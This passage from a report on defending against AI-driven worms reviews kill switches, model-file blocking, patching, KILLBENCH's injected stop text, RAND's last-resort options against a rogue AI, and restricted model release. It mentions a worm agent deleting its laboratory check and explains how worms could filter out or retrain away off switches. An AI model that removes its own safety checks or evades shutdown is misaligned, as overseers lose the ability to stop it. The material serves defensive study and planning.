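
Shutting off the few graphics processors that run a worm's model would do more to stop the worm than cleaning many ordinary machines. In the Toronto network, that might mean shutting off two or three processors.

If the processors belong to a cloud company, the company can suspend the account, slow the machines down or cut their power. It doesn't need a warrant to enforce its own terms. Cutting the power by hand is safer than sending a shutdown command, because a worm with full control of a machine might block the command. The company loses only a dishonest customer if the attacker rented the machine, but shutting down a stolen account also stops its owner's work.

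Attackers who lose a cloud account can rent processors again under another name. Cloud companies often check little more than a new customer's means of payment. Stricter identity checks would slow attackers down, but wouldn't help with processors the worm takes over at universities or businesses. Defenders would have to contact each owner, and if an owner abroad refused to cooperate, they would need help from that country's authorities.

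This switch works best early. If defenders have an independent 90% chance of finding each machine that runs the model, they have a 73% chance of finding all of them when there are three, but only a 12% chance when there are 20. Any machine they miss could run the model for the surviving copies and help the worm spread again. The switch would also lose much of its value if small models became good enough to run attacks from household devices, as Zhou and Freeman expect.

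### Blocking the model file

If a worm downloaded its model from a public website for each new victim, as Zhou and Freeman suggested, the company that runs the website could remove the file within minutes, without a court order. Legitimate users would also lose access to it, including businesses whose systems download the model automatically.

Blocking the file on the website would probably gain defenders very little time. Downloading a 13-gigabyte model takes about 17 minutes on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. If the website were blocked, a new copy of the worm could get the file from another victim in about an hour and a half at a typical home upload speed. The extra 70 minutes would hardly slow a worm that takes days to double. The block would work much better against a worm whose author had provided no second source, but an AI agent might be able to arrange one itself.

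Leaving the file up and watching who downloads it could be more useful than removing it. The website's records, like a sinkhole's, would contain the addresses of newly infected machines, though mixed with those of ordinary users. The website might also send known infected machines a harmless file, as the French gendarmes did with Retadup's empty update. A careful author would have the worm check the file's fingerprint and reject the substitute, but the worm would still have to find the model elsewhere.

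### Patches that install themselves

AI has already made patches much quicker to write. After the Morris worm, some manufacturers took more than a month to supply fixes for two flaws. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86% and repaired 68% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code. The average task took 45 minutes and cost $152.

Organisations are still slow to install patches. Verizon reported in 2024 that they took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. If they fixed the same share of the remaining flaws each day, they would fix about 6% in the five days that the Toronto worm took to reach half its network. Industrial equipment is harder to patch. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a survey of 150 organisations in which only 15% installed patches on such equipment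 monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many feared interrupting operations.

Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* cites a public tally in which attackers first use a flaw, on average, less than one day after it is announced. That average depends partly on how the tally treats flaws that attackers were already using before the announcement, but even several weeks would be too short for many organisations to patch their systems.

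Installing every patch automatically would close much of the gap, but it would also break some software and restart some machines at bad times. Attackers who take over a company that sends automatic updates can also use them to break into its customers' systems, which is how NotPetya reached M.E.Doc's customers.

Patches also don't fix the reused passwords and insecure settings that the Toronto worm exploited. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm into a tool that finds and repairs weaknesses. An organisation could run it on its own network, with permission and without letting it copy itself. But a tool that can change settings on every machine would attract attackers.

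### A compulsory off switch inside the model

Providers of hosted models can already close accounts and block requests. A law could require all of them to be able to do this quickly, at any hour, and specify who may order it. That would help against malware such as LameHug, at least until the attackers moved to another provider or an open-weight model. Providers would rarely want to stop a whole model, because that would cut off all their customers.

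An open-weight model runs on other people's machines, so its developer would have to build an off switch into the files before releasing them. One option is for the software that loads the model to start it only after a server grants permission. Anyone who can edit the software can delete that check, as the Toronto agent did with its laboratory check.

The developer could instead train the model to stop working whenever it reads a secret phrase. This would be harder to find and delete, because the behaviour would be spread across the model's weights. A worm's author could still try to train it away, or have another program filter out the phrase before the model reads it. Using an older model would be easier still, since a new law would not add a switch to files people have already downloaded.

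A secret phrase also stops being secret once defenders use it, because they would have to send it to infected machines. Anyone who recorded it could then send it to a hospital or bank that used the same model. A digital signature would prevent this if the switch required a fresh order signed with a key that only one authority held. But ordinary software would have to check the signature, and a worm's author could delete that software. Honest users would probably leave the switch in place, so an attacker who stole the key could shut down their systems while the worm kept running.

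A built-in off switch is more promising when the worm's author wants one. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, was set to erase itself in 2012. A government that built an AI-driven worm might include a similar limit, though it would have to put the limit where the agent couldn't edit it.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) explores a kill switch that doesn't depend on the model's developer. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, inserts text into the second web page a malicious agent opens and checks whether the agent stops. It uses four kinds of text and doesn't adapt them to the agent's task or model. One kind is a legal notice citing American, British and European laws, on the theory that a model trained to be safe will respect it.

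The owner of a server could put text meant to stop a worm where the worm would read it, for example in the message shown at login. Defenders who knew which open-weight model the worm used could test different texts on their own copy of the model. But the text would affect only copies of the worm that read it, and the worm's author could filter it out or retrain the model to ignore it. The text might also stop legitimate agents, which would let a vandal disable a company's AI assistants by posting it on a web page they visit.

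### RAND's three last resorts

Vermeer (2025) examined three far more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the US research institute RAND. The measures are for a scenario in which an AI is spreading around the world and threatens a catastrophe, a much greater danger than any worm built so far. Vermeer considered only measures that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice, which excluded local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres. Vermeer made a preliminary analysis of what each measure would require but did not test any of them.

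One proposal is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. The electromagnetic pulse would create high voltages in wires and antennas, which can destroy attached electronics. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would produce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing centres may have similar protection. Each warhead would expose roughly 100,000 square kilometres to more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

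The pulses could cripple power grids while leaving many computers intact, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that the measure may not be viable and that authorities who know where the AI is running would do better to cut the power there.

A second measure is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks the United States could attempt in three ways:

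- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those networks are probably based outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller ones.
- **Disabling domain names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers, on which the system that turns domain names into numeric addresses depends. Nine are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more feasible route. Other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.
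- **Disconnecting cables.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer thinks that disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible.

Disabling domain names might disrupt people's work more than it slowed the worm. Code Red and Slammer picked numeric addresses at random, so they would have kept spreading while people lost access to websites and email. Any shutdown would also leave existing copies running, and a worm could keep spreading inside an office without an outside connection. Responders would then have to remove it without the network they normally use to send warnings and patches, as many sites did in 1988.

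The third measure is to release other AI programs. Vermeer's "digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the machines' processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would follow the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. The hunter's operators could give it whole data centres, a clear advantage over the rogue AI, which would have to steal its computing power.

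These programs would be difficult to control. A hunter with strict limits might lose to a rogue AI that had none, but loosening the limits enough for it to win might create a second rogue AI. An off switch in the vermin would let people remove them afterwards, though the rogue AI might find it and use it first. Vermeer calls such programs highly speculative but still considers them more likely to work than the other two measures.

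That ranking is partly due to how poor the alternatives are. Welchia, a far simpler program, overloaded networks while deleting Blaster, and digital vermin would deliberately take processing power from hospitals and telephone networks. A hunter that ran only where owners had agreed would avoid most of the legal and practical objections and wouldn't need to spread by itself. But it would miss computers whose owners do nothing, like those on which Conficker survived for years.

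Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, so prevention matters most, and that countries should coordinate their response in advance. The conclusion about existing tools depends partly on the study's assumption that the United States acts alone and at short notice. With agreements in place, several countries could together shut off particular data centres and networks, which would do much less damage.

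### Restricted release and a head start for defenders

One way to prevent a worm is to limit who can use the AI models that would help build it. In a survey that ran from July 2025 to January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) how much this would help. Each wave had 17 to 21 respondents. The questions were about worms that destroy or encrypt data, as WannaCry did, and about AI that helps a person write the exploit, so the results apply only indirectly to a worm that carries its own model.

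Respondents considered a hypothetical model that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. Such an exploit spreads without any action by the user, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. If the model were open-weight and had no safeguards, the median expert estimated a 41% chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster estimated 15%. These figures were 3.5 and 3 times as high, respectively, as the same groups' estimates without such a model.

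The survey compared this unrestricted release with two other policies. Under one, the model stays on its developer's servers and refuses to find flaws or write exploits. Under the other, the public gets only that restricted version for four months, while defenders use an unrestricted one. The defenders are Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of vulnerability researchers. After four months, the developer releases the model as open-weight with no safeguards.

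The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. They thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers, since more skilled attackers could get around refusals. Many also worried that a sophisticated group would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others.

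Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough, because defenders have so many systems to protect. Verizon's figures support this doubt. Even if defenders found every important flaw on the first day and patches were ready at once, organisations that fixed half their remaining flaws every 55 days would still have about 22% left after four months. Other respondents objected that attackers could keep using the model after its release to find new flaws, which would cancel much of the benefit.

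The survey predates Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Median forecasts had put the arrival of a model that could help hackers this much between 2029 and 2032, and Halstead and Righetti now call those forecasts conservative. They haven't examined Mythos in depth, but find it hard to rule out that an open-weight version without safeguards would meet the survey's definition.

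Anthropic at first limited Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations. This resembles the head start described in the survey, except that Anthropic did not plan to release the model's files afterwards. Even so, defenders may have only a limited head start. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, as the Singapore Consensus estimates, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between July 2026 and April 2027.

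### Government readiness

RAND has also rehearsed how the US government might respond to such a program. In the exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack. In the second round, set about a week later, RAND told them that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had no known motive and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

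Participants wanted a better way to tell who or what was behind the attack, because the response abroad would depend on it. A government that mistook a worm for an attack by another state might retaliate against a country whose help it needed to shut off infected machines. Participants also wanted a detailed response plan in place before a real crisis. The week's delay was scripted, so it doesn't show how long attribution would take.

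Other studies give governments similar advice. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and that developers, government departments and AI safety institutes coordinate across sectors and borders. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) calls for more such exercises, more AI expertise in government and more resilient infrastructure.

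It is unclear whether any government or response team had adopted a plan specifically for an AI-driven worm by December 2026, and some governments might keep such a plan secret. Guan and colleagues disclosed the threat to several Canadian government bodies before publishing their paper. Existing arrangements would cover part of the response, since response teams can pass on warnings, cloud companies can suspend accounts, and American judges can authorise the FBI to delete malware. A plan would still need to specify who can order a cloud company to shut off a customer's processors outside office hours, and who compensates the customer if the order was a mistake.
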